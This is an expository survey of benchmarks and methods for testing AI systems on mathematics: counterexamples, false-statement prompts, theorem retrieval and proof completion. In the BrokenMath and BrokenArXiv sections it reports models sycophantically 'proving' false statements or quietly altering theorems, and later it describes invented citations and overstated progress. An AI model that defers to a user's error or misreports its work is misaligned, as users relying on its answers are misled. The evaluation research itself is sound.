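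Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, gives a practical reason to want such explanations. If mathematicians understood the new ideas in all 372 papers, they could use those ideas for other things, some of practical value. Aaronson grants that this reason doesn't apply to anyone happy to let AI do the understanding and applying too.

Even people who want human understanding could get it from a model's explanation. Boldt argues for human authors partly on the grounds that experts still have a better overview of their field than models do. To check whether this overview leads to better explanations, testers could give one group of readers a human explanation of a proof and another group a machine explanation of the same proof, both unlabelled, and compare how well the groups then solve a related problem.

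## Examples and counterexamples

A user who knows that the sum A + B of two compact sets is compact may ask whether the sum of two closed sets is always closed. It is not. On the real line, let A be the set of integers and B the set of integer multiples of √2. Both sets are closed, but A + B, the set of all numbers m + n√2 with integers m and n, is not.

The number √2 − 1 ≈ 0.41 belongs to A + B, and so do all its powers, because the product of two numbers of the form m + n√2 has the same form. These powers get arbitrarily small. If s is one of them, then its multiples s, 2s, 3s and so on also belong to A + B, and one of them lies within s of 1/2. So A + B comes arbitrarily close to 1/2. But it does not contain 1/2, since 1/2 = m + n√2 would make √2 rational unless n = 0, and then m would be 1/2. A closed set contains every point it comes arbitrarily close to, so A + B is not closed.

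Another assistant might choose the curve y = 1/x for x > 0 and the horizontal axis, two closed sets in the plane whose sum is the upper half-plane without its edge. A third might take the negative integers and the numbers n + 1/(n + 1) for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Their sum contains 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, but not their limit, 0. All three responses are correct, but they have no sets in common, so the grader has to verify each example separately. Different proofs of a theorem, by contrast, at least establish the same statement about the same objects.

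### What a grader has to check

1. *The objects are of the right kind.* A and B must be subsets of a topological vector space, such as the real line.
2. *The hypotheses hold.* The two sets are closed because different points of the same set are at least 1 apart. Two open intervals also have a sum that is not closed, but they refute nothing.
3. *The conclusion fails.* The integers and the multiples of 3/2 look like a similar example, but their sum is the set of multiples of 1/2, which is closed.
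4. *The justification is correct.* A response could name the right sets and then argue that A + B is not closed "because it is infinite".
5. *The example refutes what the user meant.* Suppose the question is whether A and B must be compact if A + B is. The empty set and the whole real line are a counterexample, because their sum is empty and the empty set is compact. But the user almost certainly had nonempty sets in mind. A better response takes the rational numbers from 0 to 1 and the interval from 0 to 1, whose sum is the interval from 0 to 2.

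ChatGPT's false counterexample from 2023, two segments whose sum is a full square, passed the first two checks but failed the third. How hard these checks are depends mostly on the object.

### Finite objects that a program can check

The Jacobian conjecture, which Ott-Heinrich Keller posed in 1939, was that a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse if its Jacobian determinant, an expression built from the map's derivatives, is a nonzero constant. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, used the model Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. The counterexample is a single map from three-dimensional space to itself, as The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem* explains. The map has finitely many coefficients, so a computer algebra system can multiply out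 the determinant to check that it is a nonzero constant. Two points that the map sends to the same place then show that it has no inverse.

*ComBench* applies this kind of check to olympiad combinatorics. In 50 of its 100 problems, the model must write a proof and supply an object, such as a colouring, a graph or a tiling, in a prescribed format. One source of problems is the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Its sixth problem asks for the smallest number of rectangular tiles that can cover a 2025 × 2025 grid so that exactly one square in each row and column stays uncovered. The answer is 2112. For a 25 × 25 grid it is 32, and a program can easily check that a layout of 32 tiles obeys the rules, but showing that 31 tiles are too few requires a proof.

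An LLM judge grades the proof at 0, 1, 6 or 7 points, and a Python program accepts or rejects the object. If the program rejects the object, a high proof score drops, but a low one stays the same. The researchers chose this rule after reading highly graded proofs whose objects had failed. Many of these proofs asserted that the object exists or left it partly unspecified. The table shows average scores as percentages.

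| Model | 50 proof-only problems | Construction problems: proof | Construction problems: objects accepted | Construction problems: combined | Combined, best of four attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 62.4 | 72.3 | 75.0 | 68.4 | 77.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.1 | 68.9 | 75.0 | 64.5 | 78.3 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 43.5 | 66.3 | 75.0 | 63.4 | 83.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 37.8 | 56.1 | 62.5 | 52.6 | 67.7 |
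| Qwen3.6-35B | 17.9 | 24.9 | 40.5 | 22.7 | 32.0 |

The researchers conclude that writing proofs and constructing objects are distinct abilities, since Kimi K2.6 is far behind GPT-5.5 on the proof-only problems but ahead of it in the last column. This is weak evidence, because the six-point lead is three problems out of 50, and the top three models had the same share of objects accepted. Kimi's proofs were also only six points behind GPT-5.5's on the construction problems, compared with 19 on the others, so that half of the test may just have been easier for it.

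A program can also reject a good idea because it is in the wrong format. *ComBench* acknowledges that its programs cannot judge a valid construction that a model describes in words.

### Objects whose properties need a proof

A program cannot verify the √2 example by listing the elements of the two sets, because both are infinite. The counterexample that settled the invariant subspace problem in December 2026 is a much harder case of the same kind.

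The problem concerns ℓ², the space of infinite sequences of complex numbers whose squared absolute values have a finite sum. It is the standard example of a Hilbert space, in which vectors have lengths and angles between them. A bounded linear operator T on ℓ² is a linear map that stretches no vector by more than some fixed factor. A closed subspace is invariant if T maps it into itself. The zero subspace and the whole space are always invariant, and the question was whether every T has another closed invariant subspace. The answer is yes for a complex matrix of size 2 or more, because the matrix has an eigenvector, which spans an invariant line.

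To refute the claim that every bounded linear operator on the space has a nontrivial closed invariant subspace, an operator T must have none. This means that for every nonzero vector x, linear combinations of x, Tx, T²x and so on must come arbitrarily close to every vector in the space. If they didn't for some x, the vectors they do approach would form such a subspace. A program could test one x up to some precision, but covering every x requires a proof.

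On 2 December, Anthropic released an operator as a claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem, with a proof by an internal Claude model. The paper is five pages long, according to Antipov's *5 страниц против столетия исследований* (2026), and came with a Lean version of the proof. *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) describes an outside check of the Lean version. The auditors rebuilt it in isolation and found no missing proofs and no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones. Three independently written kernels accepted it.

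They also unfolded the definitions in the formal statement to see which space it is about. Mathematicians already had counterexamples on some Banach spaces, a broader class in which vectors have lengths but not necessarily angles, so a correct proof about one of those would have left the problem open. Go Check Yourself confirmed that the statement covers ℓ² and every other separable infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space.

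### CounterMath: matching a textbook example

Few test items come with a Lean proof, so testers have looked for methods that take less work. *One Example Shown, Many Concepts Known!* (Li, Kuang et al., 2025) introduces CounterMath, a set of 1,216 statements from Chinese textbooks of counterexamples in algebra, topology, real analysis and functional analysis. The model has to decide whether each statement is true or false and give its reasoning. Most of the statements are true, despite the dataset's name. "There are two closed sets whose sum is not closed" would be one such statement, and the integers and the integer multiples of √2 prove it. The researchers reversed under 5% of the statements to get more false ones.

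Because of this imbalance, they score the verdicts by macro F1 instead of accuracy. For each of the two verdicts,

F1 = 2PR/(P + R),

where P is the share of the model's verdicts of that kind that are right, and R is the share of the statements of that kind that it identifies. Macro F1 is the average of the two values. If 90% of the statements were true, a model that always answered "true" would have an accuracy of 90% but a macro F1 of only 47%.

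Three more measures concern the reasoning. GPT-4o extracts the examples from each response and decides whether they are equivalent to the textbook's.

| Model | Macro F1 | Responses that use examples | Examples that match the textbook | Responses with at least one match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 60.1 | 55.8% | 39.8% | 40.9% |
| GPT-4o | 59.0 | 44.7% | 19.7% | 21.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 41.8 | 76.6% | 38.9% | 41.6% |
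| QwQ-32B-Preview | 39.9 | 70.0% | 38.6% | 43.8% |

The last two columns give the rate of examples that match the textbook's, not the rate of correct examples. If the textbook uses the multiples of √2, a response with the curve y = 1/x counts as a mismatch although it is just as good. People reviewed 100 cases and agreed with 93.5% of GPT-4o's decisions about matches. This confirms that GPT-4o compares examples well, but the review did not measure how many of the mismatched examples were valid.

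The scores also depend on whether the model treats a question as calling for an example. Li, Kuang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,025 proofs that use examples, which raised the share of its responses that contained examples from 74.2% to 75.2%. Telling the original model to reason by giving examples raised the share to 79.0% and produced more matches than the training did.

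### Learning to Disprove: letting Lean check the example

Testers who require a formal proof don't need to compare answers with a textbook example, so any valid example can pass. *Learning to Disprove* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a program to translate CounterMath into Lean, which gave 1,058 usable problems. One model proposes an example in ordinary language, and a second writes a Lean proof from it.

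To train the two models, the researchers needed far more problems, so they made them from known theorems. On the real line, for instance, if A and B are closed and B is bounded, then A + B is closed. Without the word "bounded" the claim is false, and the task is to refute it. In general, take a theorem of the form

for all x, if H₁(x) and H₂(x), then C(x).

Dropping H₁ leaves a new claim. A counterexample to it is an x for which H₂(x) is true and C(x) is false. Such an x must also violate H₁, since otherwise the original theorem would make C(x) true. The models therefore earned a small extra reward for proving that something violates H₁, which gave them a training signal on problems they could not yet solve. The researchers obtained 575,039 problems from 321,929 theorems. Some have no solution, because the dropped hypothesis was never necessary.

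The trained pair solved 222 of the 1,058 problems at the first attempt and 302 within nine attempts. The next best system, DeepSeek-Prover-V2, solved 127 and 224. Some of the Lean statements are mistranslations that may be impossible to prove, so the researchers report counts instead of percentages.

Most of the improvement came from writing better Lean proofs. The two models solved 21.0% of the problems within nine attempts before either was trained. Training only the model that proposes examples raised this to 21.5%, while training only the model that writes proofs raised it to 27.7%. A low score on this test may therefore mean that a system has trouble with Lean, even if it finds good examples.

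A pass also doesn't show that the first model's proposed counterexample is correct. Lean confirms that some counterexample exists, but the proof need not use the proposed one, and the second model often didn't use it. Testing the proposed counterexample would require naming it in the formal statement.

An error in the first version of the paper shows why that statement must be correct. The paper's example was a sequence of integers whose 14th term is 103 more than its 13th. The original theorem was that if the 13th term is not 420, then the 14th is not 523. Dropping the hypothesis leaves the claim that the 14th term is never 523, so a counterexample needs a 14th term of exactly 523. The first version instead asked for a 14th term different from 523 and presented a sequence with 0 in that position as a correct response, although that sequence is consistent with the claim. Li, Li and colleagues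 corrected the error after a reader pointed it out. Lean could not have caught it, because the incorrect target is a well-formed statement with an easy proof.

### Requests to prove something false

Users may ask for a proof when they need a counterexample, for instance if they believe that sums of closed sets are closed. *BrokenMath* (Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2026) tests models on 501 requests to prove false statements. GPT-5 mini turned problems from 2025 competitions into plausible false statements, which a former olympiad medallist then revised or discarded. One original problem asks for all functions f from the integers above a certain size to the integers that satisfy f(xy + c) = f(x) + f(y). The altered version asks for a proof that a nonzero solution exists. Unlike the ill-posed questions in SOOHAK, these statements have a definite truth value.

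An LLM judge sorts the responses into four classes. An ideal response disproves the statement and recovers the original theorem. A response can also detect the error without recovering the theorem, or prove the original theorem without mentioning the change. The remaining responses are sycophantic, meaning that the model accepts the user's mistake and offers a "proof". The judge agreed with the researchers on 95% of the 240 responses they classified by hand.

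GPT-5 gave sycophantic responses to 28.5% of the requests, Gemini 3 Pro to 33.1% and DeepSeek-V3.1 to 70.1%. All three models are from 2025, so newer ones may do better. On proof problems, GPT-5 accepted 20.8% of the false versions when it could solve the original and 47.2% when the original was too difficult for it.

A model that tries to prove a false statement may be deferring to the user, or it may not recognize that the statement is false. To distinguish the two, Petrov and colleagues asked a small model, Qwen3-4B, to prove the negation of each statement. It tried to in 97.7% of cases, although it had given sycophantic responses to 55.5% of the original requests. They conclude that the model follows the request rather than a belief of its own.

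The check shows that Qwen3-4B follows the instruction in either direction. But it counts attempts, not correct disproofs, so it doesn't show whether the model could identify the true statement. A model that couldn't would behave the same way, and the effect of difficulty on GPT-5 fits this explanation. A neutral request to prove or disprove each statement would be a better test. Telling DeepSeek-V3.1 to check the problem before solving it lowered its rate by 34.4 percentage points, so it could apparently find many of the errors when asked to look. This is some evidence that deference matters too.

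A second reviewer examined 100 of the test items and found two whose errors were too obvious and one that might be true. Every model tried to prove the last one and may have been marked wrong for it.

### Statements whose truth nobody knows

When testing with an open conjecture, the tester does not know in advance whether to expect a proof or a counterexample, but Lean can check either one. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a public collection of 7,559 Lean statements, hosted by Google DeepMind. Of these, 1,642 are open problems, and most of the others are solved problems or simple tests of the definitions. People still inspect each claimed solution because the Lean statement may not express the conjecture correctly.

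Writing the statement before anyone has a solution also prevents people from tailoring it to fit the proof. After Alpöge announced the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a formal proof in the collection confirmed it against a statement that was already there.

The researchers also froze a set of 100 open problems to compare systems. In their first runs, on modest budgets, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two versions of DeepMind's AlphaProof solved none. Seventeen of the 100 have since been reclassified as solved in the collection. Thirteen of these have a formal proof and one follows from another new result, but the other three had already been settled in the literature, so a model could have answered them by finding the right paper.

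Over half the statements in the collection come from number theory and combinatorics, and many are famous or were posed by Paul Erdős. A mathematician can't use success on them to predict how an assistant will do on a conjecture from last month's preprint. Announcements of breakthroughs don't help much either, since companies choose what to announce. A company that reports 20 solved conjectures may have tried 25 or 25,000.

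Testing models on a random sample of conjectures makes it possible to estimate how often they succeed. In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) collected conjectures from recent mathematics preprints, drew 200 papers at random and took one conjecture from each. Choosing papers first kept those with many conjectures from dominating the sample. The models could answer with a proof, a counterexample or "unresolved", and the researchers passed each unresolved conjecture to a stronger model along with the earlier attempts.

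| Model | Conjectures tried | Counterexamples | Proofs | Unresolved | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 200 | 49 | 33 | 118 | $0.97 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | 118 | 15 | 11 | 92 | $0.41 |
| GPT-6 Astra Pro | 92 | 6 | 11 | 75 | $1.71 |

The models proposed a resolution for 125 of the 200 conjectures, or 62.5%. The standard error is 3.4 percentage points, so the rate for all such conjectures is probably between 56% and 69%. Counterexamples outnumbered proofs at first but not in the last row. GPT-6 Astra Pro was given only the conjectures that remained after two searches, so this doesn't mean it is worse at finding counterexamples.

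These resolutions are proposals, and the share that is correct is unknown. After a model proposed a resolution, a fresh copy of the same model reviewed it, and 84% of the resolutions passed. Such a reviewer may repeat the solver's mistakes, and Jenne and colleagues warn against reading their figures as rates of newly solved problems.

They also had a model rate how original the counterexamples were. Of those from the first two rounds that passed review, about 60% were "off-the-shelf", meaning that a specialist would have them on a standard list of things to try, and the rest were standard constructions. Five of the six from the last round needed a less obvious choice. Many of the refutations were easy partly because authors sometimes state conjectures that nobody has yet tried hard to settle, and a random sample includes these along with the difficult ones.

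Other counterexamples relied on loose wording, as the empty set did in the question about compact sums. One was the trivial group, which has a single element, and another was a graph with a single vertex, which the model labelled a "literal counterexample". The reviewing model judged that a significant portion of the counterexamples from the first two rounds refuted only an imprecise formulation, although the solvers had instructions to read each conjecture as its authors intended. Neither Lean nor a second language model can settle what those authors meant. The preprints are recent, so testers could send each counterexample to the conjecture's authors and ask them.

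## Finding definitions, theorems and earlier results

A user who has a counterexample will want to know whether it has already been published. This is one of four requests that a retrieval test has to distinguish, because each needs a different kind of response.

| Request | Example | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| From name to statement | What is the Minkowski sum of A and B? | The set of all sums a + b, in any wording |
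| From description to name | What do mathematicians call the set of all sums a + b? | The Minkowski sum, or the sumset |
| From a gap in a proof to a theorem | Which known result shows that A × B is compact? | Any theorem that has a source and applies here |
| Has this been proved already? | Has anyone proved that A + B is compact? | A source that proves it, or an account of an unsuccessful search |

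Statements of definitions and theorems are fairly easy to grade, but conventions vary. For example, Rudin's definition of a topological vector space requires single points to be closed sets, but the definition used here does not. The grader should accept both versions unless the question names a textbook.

The answer to a search question can be as short as a name, but users describe the same thing in many ways. *LeanSearch v2* (2026) tests search in Mathlib with 946 queries for 200 theorems. Each theorem has queries in up to six styles, including a formula, a nickname, a slogan and a special case. ChatGPT did comparatively well on the retrieval prompts in GHOSTS.

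A theorem that fills a gap must apply to the proof at hand. Suppose a proof in a general topological vector space needs A × B to be compact, where A and B are compact. Tychonoff's theorem shows this, because it states that every product of compact spaces is compact. The Heine–Borel theorem is just as well known, but it identifies the compact sets in the plane and doesn't apply in a general topological vector space. The assistant has to find the theorem but doesn't have to write out the missing step.

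When a user asks whether a result is already known and the assistant says "yes", the user can check the source. A "no" is harder to check, because a search can find nothing even when someone has proved the result. The author may have used different vocabulary, made the point in a passing remark, or published it somewhere the search did not reach. A good negative answer therefore describes what the assistant searched and the closest results it found, without claiming that the result is new.

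### From a paper to a ranked list

A semantic search engine for mathematics finds individual statements by meaning, whereas ordinary search engines match words and return whole papers. *Semantic Search over 9 Million Mathematical Theorems* (Alexander, Leonen and colleagues, 2026) presents TheoremSearch, which covers 9.2 million statements, almost all from the preprint server arXiv. *Matlas* (Ju, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents an engine that covers 8.07 million statements from 435,000 journal papers and 1,900 textbooks. Both engines work in four steps.

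1. *Extraction.* TheoremSearch looks in a paper's LaTeX source for the commands that mark theorems, lemmas, propositions and corollaries. Authors define these commands in many ways, so it has two fallback methods. Matlas starts from PDFs, which it converts to text. A language model writes search patterns to suit each document's formatting, then records each statement along with the earlier ones it depends on.
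2. *Making statements stand alone.* A paper might say "under these assumptions, A + B is compact", which means little by itself. For TheoremSearch, a language model reads the statement and the paper's introduction and writes a description without symbols, which the researchers call a slogan. Here it could be "the sum of two compact sets in a topological vector space is compact". Matlas instead unfolds the statements. It starts with those that depend on nothing earlier in the document, uses them to expand the statements that rely on them, and continues layer by layer. A mistake in an early definition can therefore spread to many later statements.
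3. *Embedding.* A model turns each description into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. It does the same with the user's query.
4. *Ranking.* The engine sorts the statements by the cosine of the angle between the query's vector u and the statement's vector v, which is u·v / (|u||v|). The cosine is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. To save time, TheoremSearch first picks a few hundred candidates by a cruder comparison that keeps one bit of each number.

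### Scoring a ranked list

For a single query, recall at k is the share of all relevant results that appear among the first k. The score for a test is the average over its queries. The mean reciprocal rank depends on how high the first relevant result stands:

mean reciprocal rank = (1/n) Σ 1/rankᵢ,

where n is the number of queries and rankᵢ is the position of the first relevant result for query i. A query with no relevant result adds 0.

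Suppose a test has three queries, each with one right theorem. An engine ranks the right theorem first for one query and fourth for another, and doesn't return it for the third. Recall at 3 is (1 + 0 + 0)/3 = 1/3, and recall at 4 is 2/3. The mean reciprocal rank is (1 + 1/4 + 0)/3 = 5/12, or about 0.42.

A second engine that always ranks the right theorem third has a lower mean reciprocal rank, 1/3, but its recall at 3 is 1. A mathematician who is happy to read three results should prefer the second engine. An assistant that quotes only the top result should use the first engine, because the second engine's top result is always wrong.

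### TheoremSearch against general assistants

Alexander and colleagues tested TheoremSearch on 111 queries, mostly in algebraic geometry and analysis, which they compiled with the help of three research mathematicians. The mathematicians described theorems from memory, without seeing the slogans. Each query has one target. The reranker in the last row is a model that processes the query and each slogan together before reordering the list.

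| System | Target ranked first | Target in the top 20 | Mean reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.2 with search | 11.7% | 19.8% | 0.14 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 17.1% | 27.0% | 0.20 |
| TheoremSearch | 17.1% | 45.0% | 0.24 |
| TheoremSearch with reranker | 18.9% | 45.0% | 0.27 |

TheoremSearch listed the target far more often than the assistants did, but without the reranker it put the target first no more often than Gemini. It also missed 55% of the targets, although the researchers had checked that all of them were in its collection.

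The scoring was somewhat hard on the assistants. The right theorem with the wrong number counted as a miss, although theorem numbers can change between a preprint and the published paper. The assistants also tended to list several theorems from the same paper in a row, which used up places in their lists. The gap is smaller for users who only need the right paper. A Google search restricted to arXiv returned the right paper in the top 20 for 37.8% of queries, compared with 56.8% for TheoremSearch without the reranker.

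The slogans clearly help. With a small embedding model, the engine ranked the target in the top 20 for 25.2% of queries using slogans and 9.0% using raw LaTeX. There is less evidence that the slogan writer needs to see the introduction. In a test on a smaller collection, including the introduction raised recall at 20 from 73.7% to 76.3%, which matches 56 and 58 out of 76 queries.

Ju and colleagues report no retrieval test for Matlas, so it is unclear whether unfolding works better than slogans. The two engines also cover different literature. Matlas contains papers from 180 journals often cited in the proceedings of the International Congress of Mathematicians. Its papers go back to 1826, while arXiv began in 1991. Peer-reviewed papers are safer to build on, but a user who asks whether a result is already known needs preprints too.

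### Right results that nobody labelled

The mathematicians were confident that each target appeared only once in a smaller set of papers. The main test covered millions of statements, so another paper may contain the same theorem. If an engine ranks that paper first, the user gets what they wanted, but the engine gets no credit for it because nobody labelled the paper as relevant.

Earlier tests had the same problem. For *NATURALPROOFS* (2021), Welleck, Liu and colleagues collected about 32,000 theorems and 14,000 definitions from the websites ProofWiki and the Stacks Project and from two textbooks. Given a theorem, a model had to rank up to 46,000 statements by relevance. Only the statements that the stored proof refers to, between five and six on average, counted as relevant. If the stored proof that A + B is compact uses the product A × B, facts about products count and facts about nets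 do not, although another proof uses nets. Besides recall, the researchers measured how often the top k statements included all of a proof's references. Their models did better than older search methods but had trouble with sources they had not trained on.

One remedy is to have people label everything that several engines rank highly. But a new engine may find relevant results that none of the earlier ones returned.

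*Re²Math* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can find a theorem that a proof needs. It uses 860 places where a published proof cites an outside result. The model receives the paper's setup and the part of the proof just before the citation. It writes one query for Google Scholar, receives 20 results, opens at most one source and returns a theorem from it. An LLM judge then decides whether the source supports the theorem and whether the theorem is enough for the next step of the proof. The source need not be the one cited in the paper.

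The table shows how many of 200 gaps passed each stage for four of the seven models.

| Model | Author's source among the 20 results | Source supports the theorem | Theorem also fills the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 21 | 48 | 14 |
| Grok 4 | 9 | 83 | 7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 17 | 50 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11 | 24 | 4 |

Thirteen of Claude's 14 successes used a source other than the author's, so a test that required the original citation would have rejected nearly all of them. The seven models had 42 such successes in total, of which a human reviewer confirmed 39 and rejected three.

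Most of the theorems that the models found in real sources did not fit the proof (76 of 83 for Grok). This is like citing Heine–Borel for a general topological vector space. Even when given the paper that the author had cited, Claude filled only 9 of 71 gaps, so searching was not the only difficulty.

The assistants could make only one query and open one source, so these scores don't show what an assistant can do with more time. An expert under the same limits would probably fail often too. The models are also several generations old.

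### Invented, overstated and missing citations

A citation can fail because the source does not exist, or because it exists but does not support the claim. Most published error rates measure invented or garbled references, and the rates below are not specific to mathematics. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites Walters and Wilder's 2023 finding that 55% of GPT-3.5's references and 18% of GPT-4's were entirely made up. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) cites a newer comparison of 13 models, with error rates from 14% to 95%. With a range that wide, an average would be a poor guide to any particular assistant.

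Evidence from mathematics is less precise and mixed. *QED* (2026), which describes a proof-writing system, reports that a "high percentage" of the citations in research-level proofs by Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 had errors when no separate program checked the citations. The errors included invented theorems, wrong attributions and references to papers that did not contain the cited result.

Experiences with literature search have been better. In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), by Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, Gowers writes that GPT-5 rarely invented references and that even invented ones could lead to real, useful papers. Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke, who used GPT-5 to search for solutions to open problems, did not see it invent any, though it sometimes overstated partial progress.

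The difference may come from the task. A model that searches for a paper has the paper available when it responds, while a model writing a proof may produce a citation because it needs a result to get past a difficult step. Testers should therefore check citations in both settings.

An assistant can also leave out a citation it should include. Bubeck and colleagues describe how Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan asked GPT-5 for the smallest number of checks needed by a type of error-correcting code built from graphs with n vertices. GPT-5 first answered n and falsely claimed that one of them had already asked the question on a Stack Exchange site. When they objected to its arguments, it gave a correct proof that at least ⌊n/2⌋ checks are necessary.

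The two researchers then found a matching construction themselves and believed they had a new theorem. But Noga Alon had published the result almost three years earlier, and GPT-5's proof was the same as his. GPT-5 Pro named Alon's paper when asked in a new session what it knew about the question. The first conversation would have earned full marks on a test of the proof alone.

### Published solutions to "open" Erdős problems

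Paul Erdős posed more than a thousand problems, scattered across papers and letters. In 2023 the mathematician Thomas Bloom began collecting them on a website that marks each one as open or solved. As Futurism's *Do the Math* explains, "open" meant only that Bloom did not know of a paper with a solution.

In October 2025, Sawhney and Sellke used GPT-5 to find published solutions to ten of the open problems. Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice-president, then announced that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", because GPT-5 had found references that solved the problems. Weil deleted the post.

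The false claim was in Weil's post, not in the model's response to Sawhney and Sellke. They had asked it to search for existing solutions, and it gave them the references. Olson (2025) was therefore wrong to write, in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, that the model had taken answers from the internet and presented them as its own.

The solutions were also hard to find. The solution to Problem 1043 is a brief side comment in a 1961 paper, and the paper's reviewer for a standard database had overlooked it. Most of the work behind it is in an earlier paper in German. The solution to Problem 515 follows from a more general theorem in a paper that mentions neither Erdős nor the problem.

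In one case GPT-5 added a step of its own. Problem 750 calls for graphs in which every group of m vertices contains nearly m/2 with no edges between them. A 1982 paper instead shows that nearly all the vertices in such a group can be split into two sets with no edges inside either set. GPT-5 deduced that the larger of the two sets meets the requirement. The deduction is easy and gave only a partial result on the problem, but a keyword search could not have made it. It is reasonable to say that GPT-5 discovered forgotten solutions, as long as the mathematicians who wrote the old papers get the credit for solving the problems.

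Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* reports that by early 2026, AI tools had helped get about 100 Erdős problems marked as solved, mostly through literature search. Some AI proofs that seemed new also turned out to be for problems already solved. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* recounts that Kevin Barreto posted an AI proof for Problem 333 on Christmas morning 2025, describing it as probably the first of its kind. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős himself had settled the problem in a 1977 paper.

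Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, give a fuller account of how often this happens. They ran Google DeepMind's research agent Aletheia on all 700 problems then marked open, and people graded 200 of its candidate solutions. Of these, 137 were wrong and 50 were correct only for a reading of the problem that Erdős had not intended. The other 13 addressed the real problem:

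- For five, Aletheia had found a solution in the literature.
- For four, it had produced its own solution, and people later found an earlier one.
- For four, it gave the first known solution to all or part of the problem.

The last number was originally nine, and it fell to four only because the researchers kept finding earlier work, not mathematical errors. They call this search the longest and hardest part of the project, even compared with checking the proofs. One problem was nearly identical to a question from a 2012 selection test for the Chinese olympiad team, and a passing remark in a 1981 paper had answered another. Lean cannot help with this search because it accepts a correct proof whether or not the theorem is already known.

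Feng and colleagues also warn of "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces an argument from its training data without identifying the source. They read Aletheia's reasoning logs for the four rediscovered solutions and saw no sign that it had looked up the published versions, but the logs cannot show whether it had learned the arguments in training.

### What a failed search is worth

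After the October searches, Bloom, Terence Tao and others began posting failed AI searches on the website too. Sawhney and Sellke call such a report a "soft certificate" that the literature probably contains no solution. Its strength depends on how often the search finds solutions that do exist.

Let p be the probability, before the search, that a published solution exists, and let r be the probability that the search finds it if it does. The search comes up empty if a solution exists but the search misses it, which has probability p(1 − r), or if there is none, which has probability 1 − p. The probability that a solution exists after an empty search is therefore

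p(1 − r) / (1 − pr).

Suppose the probability p that a result is already in the literature is 50%. With r = 45%, which is how often TheoremSearch places the target in its top 20 results, an empty search lowers that probability only to 35%. With r = 90%, it falls to 9%. It reaches zero only if the search never misses anything. Repeating the search helps less than an independent search would, because the same tool tends to miss the same papers.

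The best evidence anyone can offer that a solution is new is a skilled search that finds no earlier one, as with Erdős Problem 728. GPT-5.2 Pro solved the problem in January 2026, and a forum member with a strong record of finding earlier solutions to such problems searched and found none. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) still allows that one may exist.

Benchmarks of open problems depend on the same kind of search. Epoch AI argues that these benchmarks avoid contamination because the literature has no complete solution for a model to reproduce. That holds only if the problems are open, and three of the 100 in *Formal Conjectures* were not.

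## Completing and checking a proof

A mathematician who already has most of a proof may want an assistant to fill a hole in it or to look for mistakes. Tests turn these requests into four tasks. The three-line proof that A + B is compact can supply an item for each. (Line 1: A × B is compact. Line 2: addition maps it continuously onto A + B. Line 3: so A + B is compact.)

| Task | What the assistant receives | Reference answer |
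|---|---|---|
| Supply a deleted step | The proof without line 1 | A × B is compact, because A and B are |
| Finish a truncated proof | Line 1 alone | Any correct route from there to the theorem |
| Find the first error | The proof with "onto" changed to "into" in line 2 | Line 2 or line 3 |
| Repair the error | The same altered proof | "Onto", because every element of A + B is a sum a + b |

The third item has a flaw of its own. Addition does map A × B into A + B, so the altered line 2 is still true. But it no longer justifies line 3, because the argument now shows only that some subset of A + B is compact. The bad inference is therefore in line 3, and an author who stored only "line 2" as the reference answer would mark a careful response wrong.

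Repairs are harder to grade because an assistant can make a proof work by changing the theorem. For instance, if it assumes that X is the plane, the proof becomes easy but covers much less. Dekoninck and colleagues see this in BrokenArXiv, a test that asks models to prove false statements based on recent papers. Some models add an assumption or reinterpret a concept, and call the change "standard". Others alter the statement so slightly that the new version still contradicts the paper. A grader therefore has to check the proof and compare the repaired theorem with the original.

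### True responses that leave the gap open

With line 1 deleted, nothing in the proof establishes that A × B is compact, although line 3 needs it. Several responses are true, or reach a true conclusion, without filling the gap:

- "A × B is bounded, because A and B are." This is true, but bounded sets need not be compact, so line 3 still doesn't apply.
- "A × B is compact, because A + B is." The claim is true, but the reason assumes the theorem.
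- A full proof with nets. It establishes the theorem but makes no use of lines 2 and 3. This would satisfy a user who wants the theorem, but not one who wants the missing line.

The grader has to check that the new step follows from what comes before it and is enough to justify what comes after. The item should list the facts the assistant may cite. For example, if the list includes the fact that products of compact sets are compact, a step that relies on it takes one line. Otherwise the assistant has to prove it, which takes a paragraph. When the missing piece is a published theorem, the item becomes a search task like the one in Re²Math.

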